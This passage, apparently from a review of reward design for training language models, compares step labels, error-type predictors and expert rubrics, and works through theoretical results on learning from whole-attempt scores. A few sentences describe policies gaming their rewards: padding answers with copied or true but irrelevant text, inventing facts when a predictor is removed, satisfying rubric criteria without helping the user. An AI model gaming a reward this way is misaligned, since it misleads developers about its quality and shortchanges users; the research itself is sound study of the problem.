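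The best result also depended on scoring each attempt by its highest-scoring step. When they multiplied the step scores instead, as Lightman and colleagues had done, accuracy fell to 23%. They explain that other ways of combining the scores penalize an attempt for a mistake even if the model later recovers, and that multiplication favours short attempts. The highest-scoring step usually came late in the attempt, when it was easier to see whether the attempt would succeed. The best predictor may therefore have been scoring something close to the outcome, which would make the accuracy figures weaker evidence for step labels than they appear.

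### Separate predictors for separate kinds of error

A breakdown can also divide an answer by what is wrong with it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did this for paragraph-length answers based on supplied passages. They trained a separate predictor for each kind of error:

| Kind of error | Unit the predictor judges | Weight in the reward |
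|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

The relevance and fact predictors give +1 for a unit without an error and −1 for a unit with one. Each reward arrives at the end of the unit it concerns. Suppose someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence of the answer wrongly states that it takes longer, and the second correctly states that water boils at a lower temperature there. If each sentence is one unit, the first earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 because it is relevant but false, and the second earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 because it is relevant and true. The completeness predictor adds its reward at the end of the answer.

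The same group of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers marked errors and gave ordinary preferences, so the study varies the level of detail without changing who gives the feedback. The researchers contributed the expertise by writing the list of error types. Workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences or parts of sentences contained an error, so the predictors evaluate text at that level.

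On 200 test questions, workers found fewer errors of relevance and fact in answers from the policy trained on detailed feedback than in answers from the one trained on preferences. They judged the detailed-feedback policy's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. Detailed feedback clearly reduced the errors it described, but the difference in overall preference, 61 wins against 49, could easily be due to chance.

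In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues used the same predictor throughout and changed only when the policy received its reward. The predictor was Perspective, an existing tool for scoring toxic language, which they applied to short texts either once at the end or after every sentence. The reward for each sentence was how much that sentence lowered the toxicity score, so the rewards added up to the single final reward, apart from a constant. Rewarding each sentence reduced average toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single reward, and kept the text more fluent. More detailed rewards can therefore help the policy learn even without new human labels.

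### Rubrics written by experts and graded by models

Developers now often have a language model grade responses against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. An expert writes the rubric, and the model decides whether a response meets each criterion. *HealthBench*, an OpenAI benchmark by Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025), contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics from 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A response's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available, and negative scores count as zero.

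Suppose a parent asks what to do about a fever in a two-month-old baby, and a doctor writes this short rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the baby needs urgent medical assessment | +10 | Yes | No |
| Explains that fever at this age can mean serious infection | +5 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take the temperature properly | +3 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | Yes |
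| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen | −8 | Yes | No |

The positive points total 20, so response A scores (10 + 2 − 8) / 20 = 0.20 and response B scores (5 + 3 + 2) / 20 = 0.50. A doctor might well prefer A, because it sends the parent to someone who can correct the advice about ibuprofen, while B never tells the parent to get help. Each verdict in the table is correct, but adding up points can't make one criterion a condition for the rest.

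*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), used rubric scores to train policies in medicine and science. Language models wrote the criteria, guided by reference answers. The resulting policies scored higher on *HealthBench* than policies trained on a model's single overall rating. In the best version, the grading model received the whole rubric and gave one score, without adding up points. A rubric may therefore help largely by listing what the grader should look for.

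Having a model write the rubrics saves expert time but changes who decides what counts as a good answer. To measure the effect, researchers could have experts, lay people and models write rubrics for the same questions, train a policy on each set of rubrics, and ask other experts to compare the policies' answers. Scoring the answers with one set of rubrics would favour the policy trained on it.

Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, tested whether it helps to divide a reward among the skills a task requires. In their example, two attempts at a science experiment both earn 0.4. One agent failed to collect the right materials, and the other collected them but misread the results. Ordinary training would treat these attempts alike. In the new method, the policy itself grades each skill from 1 to 5, and the grades determine how the reward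 is divided:

share for a skill = total reward × (its grade − 1) / (sum of all grades − number of skills)

If the second agent gets 5 for collecting materials and 2 for interpreting results, its shares are 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32 and 0.4 × 1/5 = 0.08. If the first agent gets the opposite grades, its shares are 0.08 and 0.32. The average share for each skill is 0.20, so training encourages the second agent's collecting (+0.12) and discourages its interpretation (−0.12). This concentrates each adjustment around the step the grader considered decisive. The environment still sets the total reward, so the policy can't raise it by grading itself generously.

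The method improved scores by 11.5 points on a simulated science task and 9.8 points on a grid-navigation task. It made no difference distinguishable from noise on answering questions from Wikipedia or on a research task that already used a rubric as its reward. Terzolo and colleagues expected this pattern, because skills varied less independently on those last two tasks. But the method also let agents reflect on failed attempts and retry them, so the gains over ordinary training can't be attributed to dividing the reward alone. The reported uncertainty does not include variation between training runs.

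### What detailed predictors locate, miss and reward

The labels used to train a predictor affect what it can identify about an error. A step-trained predictor gives line 6 of the rectangle solution a low score but doesn't identify what is wrong with it. The error-type predictors of Wu and colleagues identify both the sentence and the kind of error. A rubric shows which criterion a response failed, though usually not where. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), orders these methods by how much they compress the feedback, from full written critiques, which preserve the most information, through step labels, to a single number, which preserves the least.

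Dividing quality into parts also makes omissions more dangerous. A person giving an overall verdict can react to a problem nobody anticipated, whereas a list of criteria rewards only what is on it. Wu and colleagues showed the effect by removing one predictor at a time:

| Predictor removed | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Copied long passages from the source, making answers about 75% longer |
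| Facts | Answered directly without using the source, and often invented information |
| Completeness | Wrote concise, factual answers that left out relevant information |

Without the relevance predictor, the completeness score nearly tripled, so a developer watching only that score would have seen a large improvement.

The weights can cause trouble even when the list is complete. Under the weights above, a true but irrelevant single-unit sentence gets a reward of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, so the policy gains slightly by adding it. The gain would be 0.1 with a relevance weight of 0.4 and 0.3 with a weight of 0.2. A separate penalty for drifting from the original model limits how far the policy can exploit this, but the results still match the arithmetic. The average answer was nearly 50% longer with a relevance weight of 0.2 than with 0.4. It was also more complete and more often factually correct,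 but less relevant. Wu and colleagues present adjustable weights as a way to suit different users, which is an advantage if the developer knows what those users want.

### Whether steps exist outside mathematics

A common objection is that step labels work in mathematics because a proof has separate lines and an error can be traced to one of them, which may not be true of a legal argument or a diagnosis. Even in mathematics, the location of the first error depends on the labeling rules. *LeanPRM* labels the first unjustified step, while ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors, counts a missing justification only if it affects whether the solution is valid. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its predictor's shortfall on the benchmark, but does not test this.

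In other fields, designers often have to define what makes a step good. *VersaPRM* (2025), which describes a predictor for several subjects, requires a good step to be correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful. A true step still counts as bad if checking it would take a lot of work. Each label therefore combines several judgements, much as an overall verdict does.

Such judgements can be unreliable. *PRO-Step* (2026) trained a predictor for a system that searches for information before answering. It used a model to label each step and compared the labels with those of a more capable model. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether the thought added anything new and useful. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the sample, so the 0.12 figure is uncertain.

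*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test with human experts. Surgeons and other doctors, lawyers, and Lojban speakers reviewed arguments written by language models. Lojban is a constructed language with formal grammar rules. The reviewers marked every sentence that seemed illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. Two people reviewed each medical and Lojban argument, and three reviewed each legal one. A sentence counts as disputed if exactly one reviewer objected to it.

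| Field | Sentences | Accepted | Flawed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 268 | 119 | 104 | 45 (17%) |
| Evidence law | 254 | 104 | 92 | 58 (23%) |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 528 | 1,102 | 308 (16%) |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 1,306 | 598 | 479 (20%) |

These counts imply a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of at least 0.65 for Lojban and 0.56 for surgery. The legal figures understate disagreement, because a sentence counts as flawed, not disputed, if two of the three lawyers objected to it. Experts can therefore often agree on where a non-mathematical argument goes wrong when they label it sentence by sentence. But the label for roughly one sentence in five depends on which expert gives it.

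Experts found it harder to agree on what the problem was. Recchia and colleagues used a language model to check whether experts' descriptions of an error matched the reference description. The descriptions matched for 87% of flawed Lojban sentences and 85% of surgical ones, although the surgical test had only 39 flawed sentences and combined the views of three clinicians. The figure was 59% in law and 34% for a set of difficult medical questions, where a clinician had to describe what was wrong with a model's whole answer.

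Programmers' descriptions of the error matched least often (26%) when an explanation of a computer program reached the right conclusion for flawed reasons. But these are the cases where step labels should add most to a final verdict. A designer could ask experts only to mark where the error is, which seems more reliable than asking them to name it, but this would lose the information needed for a separate predictor for each type of error.

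### What the labels cost

Finding the first mistake in a solution may take little more work than judging the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer key, a person has to look for a mistake to decide whether a solution is correct. Once they find one, recording its location takes only a moment. But if a program can check the answer, trajectory labels take almost no work, while step labels still need people or a model. Quality control also adds work. Lightman and colleagues collected 1.09 million step labels but had about 800,000 for training after they set aside labels used for checks and labels from tasks that labelers couldn't complete.

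Wu and colleagues argue that marking errors costs no more than giving preferences, because both took workers about six minutes per question and they paid $1.65 per question for either. In that time, workers either marked the errors in one answer and wrote a corrected version, or compared four answers in all six possible pairs. The cost was therefore the same per question but not per answer reviewed. Both tasks were much faster than writing a full answer from scratch, which took about 15 minutes.

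Difficult specialist work takes longer. Clinicians working for Recchia and colleagues spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, choosing their own answer and reviewing the model's. Two clinicians worked on every question. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither chose the official answer, so the researchers marked those questions as unreliable and left them out of the main results. The questions were multiple-choice and selected to be hard for the model, so clinicians would probably miss the right answer less often in routine work.

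Once an expert has written a rubric for a question, a model can use it to score any number of responses. Step labels require more repeated work, because each label describes one solution and an improving policy soon produces others that need their own labels. *HealthBench* has about ten criteria per conversation, so writing them is a substantial job, but a team can reuse them throughout training. Whenever the policy finds a way to satisfy the criteria without helping the user, someone with enough knowledge must notice the gap and revise the rubric.

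## When labels on whole attempts are enough, and when they are not

Labeling every step takes a lot of work, but a predictor can sometimes learn each step's value from scores for whole attempts. Suppose a task has three possible steps, *a*, *b* and *c*. Each attempt uses two of them, and its score is the sum of their values. The attempt with *a* and *b* scores 3, *a* and *c* scores 4, and *b* and *c* scores 5. Adding the three scores counts every step twice, so *a* + *b* + *c* = 12 / 2 = 6. Subtracting each score from 6 gives the value of the step that attempt left out, so *c* = 3, *b* = 2 and *a* = 1.

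Now suppose *a* and *b* always occur together, so that attempts contain either only *a* and *b* or all three steps. These attempts score 3 and 6, respectively, so *c* must be worth 3. But *a* and *b* could be worth 1 and 2, or 10 and −7, and more attempts of the same kind cannot determine their separate values.

This does no harm as long as the trained policy also takes *a* and *b* together, because the predicted total is right however the predictor divides it between them. If the policy can take *a* without *b*, a predictor that assigns 10 to *a* and −7 to *b* will push it to do so. This is a coverage problem, because the data lack a situation that the trained policy will meet.

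### Covering steps instead of whole attempts

A long task has far more possible attempts than possible steps, so it matters whether the data have to cover attempts or only steps. Suppose a corridor has 20 rooms, each with a left and a right door to the next room. The policy that collected the data chose doors at random, and the new policy always goes left. Each left door is used in half of the recorded attempts and in all of the new policy's attempts, a ratio of 2. The random policy had a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of going left in all 20 rooms, so the ratio for whole attempts is 1,048,576.

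Earlier analyses of learning from whole-attempt labels mostly relied on the ratio for whole attempts. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the much smaller ratio for single states and actions is enough when step rewards add up to the score. They start with a fixed set of attempts, each labelled with its true total reward. The predictor is the reward function that minimises

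sum over all attempts of (predicted total − recorded total)²

where the predicted total is the sum of the predicted step rewards. With high probability, the error in the average total that this predictor gives for a new policy is then at most

constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, also called the horizon, and n is the number of labelled attempts. C is the largest ratio for any state and action, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The guarantee assumes that the true reward function is one of the candidates and that totals lie between 0 and 1. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many for the same error. The constant is unspecified, so the formula shows how the number of attempts needed grows but can't be used to calculate it.

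The result is surprising because errors on individual steps can cancel out. A predictor could overrate one step, underrate the next and still match every recorded total. A new policy might then combine steps so that the errors no longer cancel.

A small example shows why this usually can't happen. Two routes lead to a doorway, from the left and from the right, and two lead on from it, upstairs and downstairs. In the data, left then up scores 5, left then down scores 7, and right then up scores 6. Going down instead of up adds 2 points, so right then down must score 8, although nobody has tried it.

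Suppose the predictor overrated the left route by 0.3 but got the right route correct. To match both scores for the left route, it would have to underrate up and down by 0.3 each. It would then predict 5.7 for right then up, and the fit would penalise the mismatch. The errors can cancel only if the predictor overrates both routes to the doorway by the same amount and underrates both routes onward by that amount. In that case, the total for right then down is also correct.

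Jia and colleagues' proof extends this reasoning to every state along the way. It relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends on the current state and not on how the agent got there. The predictor may never learn the true reward for each step, but it gets the totals right for new combinations of familiar steps.

A developer can therefore fit a predictor to half of the data, use it to fill in step rewards for the other half, and run any standard algorithm that learns from recorded step rewards. The guarantee for this procedure holds only if the data cover every policy the algorithm might produce. Jia and colleagues also analyse a cautious version, which chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable explanation of the data. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only the best policy.

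Language models fit the theory less well. When a model writes one word at a time, the state is the entire text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that the ratio for states and actions is then essentially as large as the ratio for whole attempts. Guarantees for step labels depend on the same ratio, so the two kinds of label remain comparable, but the guarantees are weak for both.

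Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of step labels in experiments probably comes from the algorithms, not from whole-attempt labels fundamentally lacking information. Their theorem gives this only limited support for long texts. A neural network may still treat as alike two solutions that reach the same equation, which would restore some of the doorways, but the ratio does not account for such similarities.

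### Why an advantage can serve as a reward and a Q-value may not

Developers who judge a step by how often a model's continuations from it succeed are estimating the *Q-function*, the average total reward from taking an action and then following a given policy. The action's *advantage* is this value minus the policy's average total reward from the same state. Jia and colleagues prove that a policy's advantage function is a sound step reward, while using its Q-function instead can lead to the wrong behaviour.

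Their counterexample has only two steps, which can be pictured as an agent entering room B or room C and then opening one of two boxes. The policy used for the estimates enters B and would open the second box in either room.

| Choice | True reward | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First box in B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second box in B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
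| First box in C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Second box in C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The best plan is to enter B and open the first box, for a true total of 1. An agent that adds up Q-values gets 0 + 1 = 1 for this plan but 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 for entering C and opening the first box there. It therefore chooses C and earns a third of a point less than the best plan, because the Q-values count the expected reward in room C once at the door and again at the box.

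The advantages add up to 1 for the plan in B and 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 for the plan in C, which matches the true totals. In general, the advantages collected by a new policy add up, on average, to its true total minus the total of the policy used for the estimates. The subtracted total is the same for every new policy, so the best policy stays the same whichever policy is used for the estimates.

The proof assumes attempts of fixed length, which rules out cases like the delivery van that collected points by driving in circles. It also assumes that the advantages are accurate in every state a policy might reach. The counterexample shows that Q-values can mislead, but not how often they do in practice.

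### What whole-attempt labels cost when steps add up

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) measured more exactly how much is lost when step labels are missing. They allow labels to contain random error, as long as the average label for an attempt equals its true total reward. Their method fits step rewards to the labels and uses the same kind of caution as Jia and colleagues' second version.

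With good coverage, it needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts to find a policy within ε of the best, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ren and Xie also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. An earlier result shows that learning from step rewards takes at least on the order of H³/ε² attempts. Whole-attempt labels therefore increase the number of attempts needed by at most a factor of about H, or about 20 for a task with 20 steps.

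The worst case is a simple task with two actions at each step and no randomness in how it unfolds. Ren and Xie conclude that the extra difficulty comes entirely from compressing H rewards into one number.

Step labelling reduces the number of attempts needed but not, at this level of precision, the number of labels. It needs at least H³ attempts with H labels each, which is H⁴ labels, and whole-attempt labelling needs H⁴ attempts with one label each. Needing fewer attempts is a large benefit for a robot, whose every attempt takes time and causes wear, and a much smaller one for a language model that can easily write thousands of solutions. The count also treats all labels as equally quick to give, although judging a whole attempt usually takes longer than judging a step.

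The bound also allows for very erratic labels. A label between 0 and 20 can have a variance of up to 100. If people scored each of 20 steps from 0 to 1 with independent errors, the variance of the sum would be at most 5. A team with more consistent evaluators may need fewer attempts than the formula gives.

The formulas in the two papers are not directly comparable, because Jia and colleagues scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, while Ren and Xie let each step earn up to 1 and the total reach H. On Ren and Xie's scale, Jia and colleagues' result requires on the order of H⁵/ε² attempts, so Ren and Xie's newer result requires fewer by a factor of H.

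Both papers extend their results to comparisons between whole attempts. Only the method's loss changes, becoming the cross-entropy loss of the Bradley–Terry model. Ren and Xie find the same growth with H, multiplied by constants that depend on how evaluators' choices relate to differences in reward.

Those constants can be large. The error bound of Jia and colleagues contains the factor V × e^(2V), where V is the highest possible total, so raising V from 1 to 5 multiplies the bound by about 15,000. They regard this exponential growth as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, evaluators choose the better of two attempts 99.3% of the time when the totals differ by 5 points and 99.8% of the time when they differ by 6. Their answers therefore contain little information about the size of a large difference. Comparing attempts of similar quality avoids this problem, though people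 find such pairs harder to judge.

### When every step has to be right

These guarantees assume that step rewards add up. In some tasks, the attempt succeeds only if every step is right, so the outcome is the product of the step results and a single 0 makes it 0. Ren and Xie show that the number of attempts needed can then grow exponentially. In the worst case, after n labelled attempts, the learned policy's chance of success falls short of the best policy's by an average of at least

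¼ × (1 − n / 2^(H−1))

To bring this down to 1/8, n / 2^(H−1) must be at least ½, so n must be at least 2^(H−2). For 20 steps that is 2¹⁸ = 262,144 attempts, and every further step doubles the number.

A combination lock with 20 two-way switches shows the difficulty. If each attempt sets the switches at random, only one attempt in 1,048,576 opens the lock. Every other attempt is labelled "failed", which rules out one combination and leaves the rest equally likely. The data cover single steps very well, since each switch is in the right position in half of the attempts, but the label almost never depends on any one switch. With step labels, one attempt would be enough, because a tick or cross for each switch reveals the entire combination.

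Ren and Xie measure this loss with a coefficient that compares how much two candidate sets of step rewards differ with how much the resulting outcomes differ. In the lock, two combinations that differ in one switch imply different rewards for one step in every attempt, but different outcomes in only 2 of the 1,048,576 settings, so the coefficient is at least 524,288. Ren and Xie prove that the number of attempts needed no longer grows exponentially when the coefficient stays small and the steps combine in a suitably regular way.

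The danger is greatest when the data contain hardly any successes. By contrast, a policy that sets each of the 20 switches correctly 95% of the time opens the lock in 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of attempts. Each switch is then usually in the correct position, and the few attempts where it is wrong all fail, so the labels quickly show which position is right.

This may help explain why step labels added little when Uesato and colleagues tested them on school problems, which the model often solved, but clearly helped when Lightman and colleagues tested them on harder problems.

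Even with step labels, a designer must decide how to combine them. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, points out that a policy with 99% accuracy on each of 100 steps gets 99 right on average but completes only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of attempts without an error. Rewarding the number of correct steps can therefore produce attempts that are nearly right but still fail.

Rewarding only flawless attempts gives a policy little credit for small improvements while it still makes frequent mistakes. If it gets each of 100 steps right 95% of the time, a small improvement in per-step accuracy raises this reward only about 0.6% as much as it raises the number of correct steps. Emadi suggests rewarding the number of correct steps at first, then gradually shifting the weight to flawless attempts as the policy improves.

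### Failures in two steps

Whole-attempt labels can also fail on short tasks. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a two-step task in which the agent has to find a hidden direction in a space with many dimensions. The agent guesses a direction in the first step, and the guess determines the reward in both steps. The first reward rises as the guess gets closer to the hidden direction, and the second falls by the same amount. A correct guess also earns a small bonus. In the table, alignment is 1 for a correct guess and lower for worse ones.

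| Alignment of the guess | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.000 | 0.778 |

With step rewards, the agent can tell whether its guesses are getting closer, and the number of attempts it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of dimensions. If it sees only totals, every wrong guess looks the same, so it has to try the candidates one at a time, and their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The example is contrived, because the two rewards cancel exactly, but it shows that credit assignment can be hard even in a short task.

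Chen and colleagues also have a positive result for agents that collect their own data. With totals scaled to between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs on the order of H³/ε² attempts, multiplied by a measure of how many reward and value functions the learner has to consider and by *coverability*. Coverability measures how hard it would be for even the best conceivable dataset to cover everything the available policies might do. In the hidden-direction task, any dataset would have to cover an exponential number of first moves, so coverability is enormous and the two results are consistent. An agent that sees step rewards doesn't need exponentially many attempts, because those rewards have a simple relationship to the direction that lets it learn from wrong guesses.

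The algorithm fits step rewards and estimates of future reward together, and favours the combination that predicts the most reward while still fitting the data. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the predictor first and exploring afterwards can fail. In their example, every action at the first step earns the same reward, and at the second step the agent chooses between actions A and B. The predictor has two candidate reward functions.

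| Reward function | First step | Action A | Action B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the agent has tried only B, both functions match the recorded total of 0.39 exactly. If the fit selects the false one, B looks better than A, so the agent keeps choosing B and never collects the observation that would expose the mistake. The agent loses only 0.01 per attempt, but it keeps losing that amount however many attempts it makes. An agent that considers both functions would notice that A might earn 0.40 and try it.

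The system of Christiano and colleagues also trains its policy on a predictor it has already fitted. Its policy chooses actions partly at random, so it would probably try A eventually. The example is a better warning for policies that have almost stopped varying their actions.

### How far back a final result can reach

Emadi studies the narrower question of whether we can tell from the final successes and failures of many attempts if a particular step was good or bad. In his model, each partial attempt belongs to a category such as "on track" or "off track", and later steps make these categories harder to tell apart.

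The share of the statistical difference that survives each later step is at most η (eta), where 1 means that nothing is lost and 0 that everything is. If Δ² is the size of the difference just after the step in question, at most η^k × Δ² remains k steps later. A reliable test needs roughly 1 / (η^k × Δ²) outcomes or more. Solving for k gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the end at which n outcomes can still reveal the quality of a step:

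critical horizon ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

For n = 10,000 outcomes and Δ² = 0.2, nΔ² is 2,000. The critical horizon is then 7.60 / 0.163 ≈ 47 steps at η = 0.85, and 7.60 / 0.105 ≈ 72 steps at η = 0.90. At η = 0.85, doubling the number of outcomes adds only about four steps, and judging a step 100 steps before the end would take about 57 million outcomes.

An η of 0.85 requires little blurring. It corresponds roughly to a 4% chance at each step that an attempt on track goes wrong, and a 4% chance that one off track recovers. The gap in the chance of success between a good start and a bad one then shrinks by 8% per step, from 100 percentage points to 2 after 47 steps.

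Checking an attempt partway through helps because the quality of a step then only has to be visible at the next checkpoint. If every later step obscures that quality equally, evenly spaced checkpoints work best. The minimum number of checkpoints is the number of steps, H, divided by the critical horizon, rounded up, minus one. With a critical horizon of 47, a 50-step process needs at least one checkpoint, ideally in the middle. A 100-step process needs at least two, which, when evenly spaced, leave stretches of at most 34 steps.

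When some steps blur the difference more than others, each step has its own η and uses ln(1/η) of a budget of about ln(nΔ²). Emadi proves that placing each checkpoint as late as the budget allows minimizes the number of checkpoints. With the budget of 7.60 above, a checkpoint can come after as many as 46 steps at η = 0.85, but only 21 at η = 0.70.

Running many continuations from the same starting point helps less if their results are correlated. Emadi calculates that with a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations give only about as much information as five independent ones. This matters most when a few starting points are used to represent a whole category of steps. If a developer is judging one exact piece of text and samples each continuation independently, the results have no such correlation.

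Emadi's limit applies to tests that use only the final outcomes. A learner that can recognise the categories along the way can also learn which late states usually lead to success, then which earlier states usually lead to those, and so on back to the start. In the example with the 4% chances, each of these connections is easy to estimate, even though the direct connection between an early step and the result is weak. The critical horizon is therefore too pessimistic for tasks with recognisable intermediate states, and most relevant where partial attempts are hard to classify.

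A weak connection between an early step and success can also mean that the step hardly matters. If a good start raises the chance of success by only 2 percentage points, a policy that always starts badly succeeds only 2 points less often than one that always starts well. As the policy makes fewer mistakes in later steps, η rises, so the early step matters more and also becomes easier to judge. This argument doesn't hold if people care about the step itself, as when a doctor's reasoning has to be sound even if the patient recovers.

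### What separates the easy cases from the hard ones

In the table, C stands for each paper's own measure of coverage, and the figures leave out constants and logarithms.

| Result | How the outcome depends on steps | Range of the total | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, fixed data | Sum | 0 to 1 | C × H³/ε² |
| Ren and Xie, fixed data | Sum | 0 to H | C × H⁴/ε² |
| Chen and colleagues, agent explores | Sum | 0 to 1 | C × H³/ε² |
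| Chen and colleagues, hidden direction | Sum of two rewards that cancel | 0 to 1 | Exponential in the number of dimensions |
| Ren and Xie, every step must be right | Product | 0 or 1 | 2^H in the worst case |
| Emadi, judging a step k steps before the end | Success or failure at the end | 0 or 1 | At least (1/η)^k |

Whole-attempt labels work well when changing one step noticeably changes the average label, whatever else happens in the attempt. In the corridor, choosing a better door raises the total by the same amount regardless of the other choices, so every attempt gives some information about every door the agent used. In the lock, by contrast, setting a switch correctly matters only when the other 19 are also correct. In the hidden-direction task, a better first move raises the first reward and lowers the second by the same amount, leaving their sum unchanged. In Emadi's model, later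 events largely overwrite the effect of an early step.

Emadi attributes the difference between his result and that of Jia and colleagues to coverage, which he says worsens exponentially with the number of steps in his setting. That is a fair description of long texts in which no state occurs twice. But the on-track and off-track example has excellent coverage, since both categories are common at every step, and a step 47 places from the end is still hard to judge from outcomes alone. The two results also concern different quantities. Jia and colleagues bound the error in a policy's total reward, and a predictor can get that total nearly right while misjudging steps that contribute little to it.

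A developer can check some of these conditions before paying for step labels. Whole-attempt labels have a good chance of being enough if a reasonable share of attempts succeed and both good and bad versions of each important step occur in varied combinations. If almost every attempt fails, the money is probably better spent on step labels, on a few checkpoints, or on first getting a policy that sometimes succeeds. The proofs don't guarantee that a particular neural network will extract the information in the labels, and practical methods for splitting a total among steps vary in how well they work.

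### Labels have to be right on average

Every positive result here assumes unbiased labels. Jia and colleagues assume that each label is the attempt's true total reward. Ren and Xie, like Chen and colleagues, allow random errors, but the average label for each attempt must still equal the true total. When evaluators compare attempts, they may sometimes choose the worse one, but their choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards.

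A shared error breaks this assumption and can't be detected from the labels. In the three-step case, suppose evaluators are impressed by *a* and give 2 extra points to any attempt that includes it. The scores become 5 for *a* and *b*, 6 for *a* and *c*, and 5 for *b* and *c*. The same arithmetic now gives *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and *c* = 3. The predictor fits every label perfectly, but *a*, which is really the least valuable step, ties with *c* for the best, and better coverage would not change that.

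Scoring an extra kind of attempt can reveal some problems. With these values, an attempt that uses all three steps should score 8. If evaluators give it 11, the steps probably don't simply add up, or the evaluators judge long attempts differently. But if they again add 2 points for *a*, they will give it 8, and this check won't reveal the problem.

Untrained evaluators make shared errors of this kind, for instance when they miss a false statement because it is written confidently. Asking the same people to label single steps would probably not help, because they would overrate *a* there too.

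## Getting step-level rewards out of whole-attempt labels

Even when whole-attempt labels contain enough information to tell good steps from bad, a developer needs a practical way to extract it. Most methods credit each step with how much the attempt's expected result changes at that step. They differ in how they estimate that result and in what they need besides the label.

### Dividing a final score among the steps

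Much of this work goes back to RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019. RUDDER trains a recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order and carries a memory forward, to predict an attempt's final score after each step. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction.

Suppose an agent has to find a key and then open a chest worth 10 points.

| Step | Predicted final score afterwards | Reward for the step |
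|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | |
| Picks up the key | 7 | +5 |
| Walks away from the chest | 6 | −1 |
| Walks back | 7 | +1 |
| Opens the chest | 10 | +3 |

The rewards add up to 8, which is the final score minus the prediction at the start. If every attempt starts from the same prediction, the best policy doesn't change, as with advantages. But the agent now gets most of its reward when it picks up the key instead of at the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reported better scores on Atari games, especially those with long delays before a reward. The scores came from the games, so no human judgement was involved.

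RED (2024) applies the same subtraction to the reward predictor of a language model. It scores the response after every token, which is a word or part of a word, and credits each token with the change in score. If the score is 0.3 after the first sentence and 1.1 after the second, the rewards for the second sentence's tokens add up to 0.8. This requires no new labels or further training of the predictor. However, the predictor learned from finished responses, so its score for half a sentence may be unreliable.

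Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing a response's score among its tokens can make training less stable. People mostly judge properties of sentences, such as whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate. A predictor's score for the whole response is already noisy, and splitting it over hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise.

Their method therefore divides the score among sentences first. It replaces each sentence with alternative versions, measures how the score of the whole response changes, and uses a bargaining formula to turn the results into a positive weight for each sentence. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and the response scores 1.2, the sentences receive 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A small network then divides each share among the sentence's tokens. Chen and colleagues report that training became more stable and that the policy matched preferences about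 as well as policies trained with competing methods.

Because the weights are positive, every sentence gets a reward with the same sign as the total. A false sentence in a response with a positive total may get a small reward, but never a penalty. RED's differences can be negative, so it could penalise that sentence if the predictor detected that it was false.

### Using a known solution to measure progress

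Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, adapted RUDDER to language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They don't need a separate network, because a language model can already calculate how likely it is to write any given text. The method has five steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program splits the reasoning at markers such as line breaks. It then merges neighbouring pieces in which the model had little uncertainty about what to write, until a set number of segments remains.
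3. After each segment, the program calculates how likely the model now is to write the known correct answer, and how likely it is to write a reference solution.
4. It credits the segment with the change in these two probabilities.
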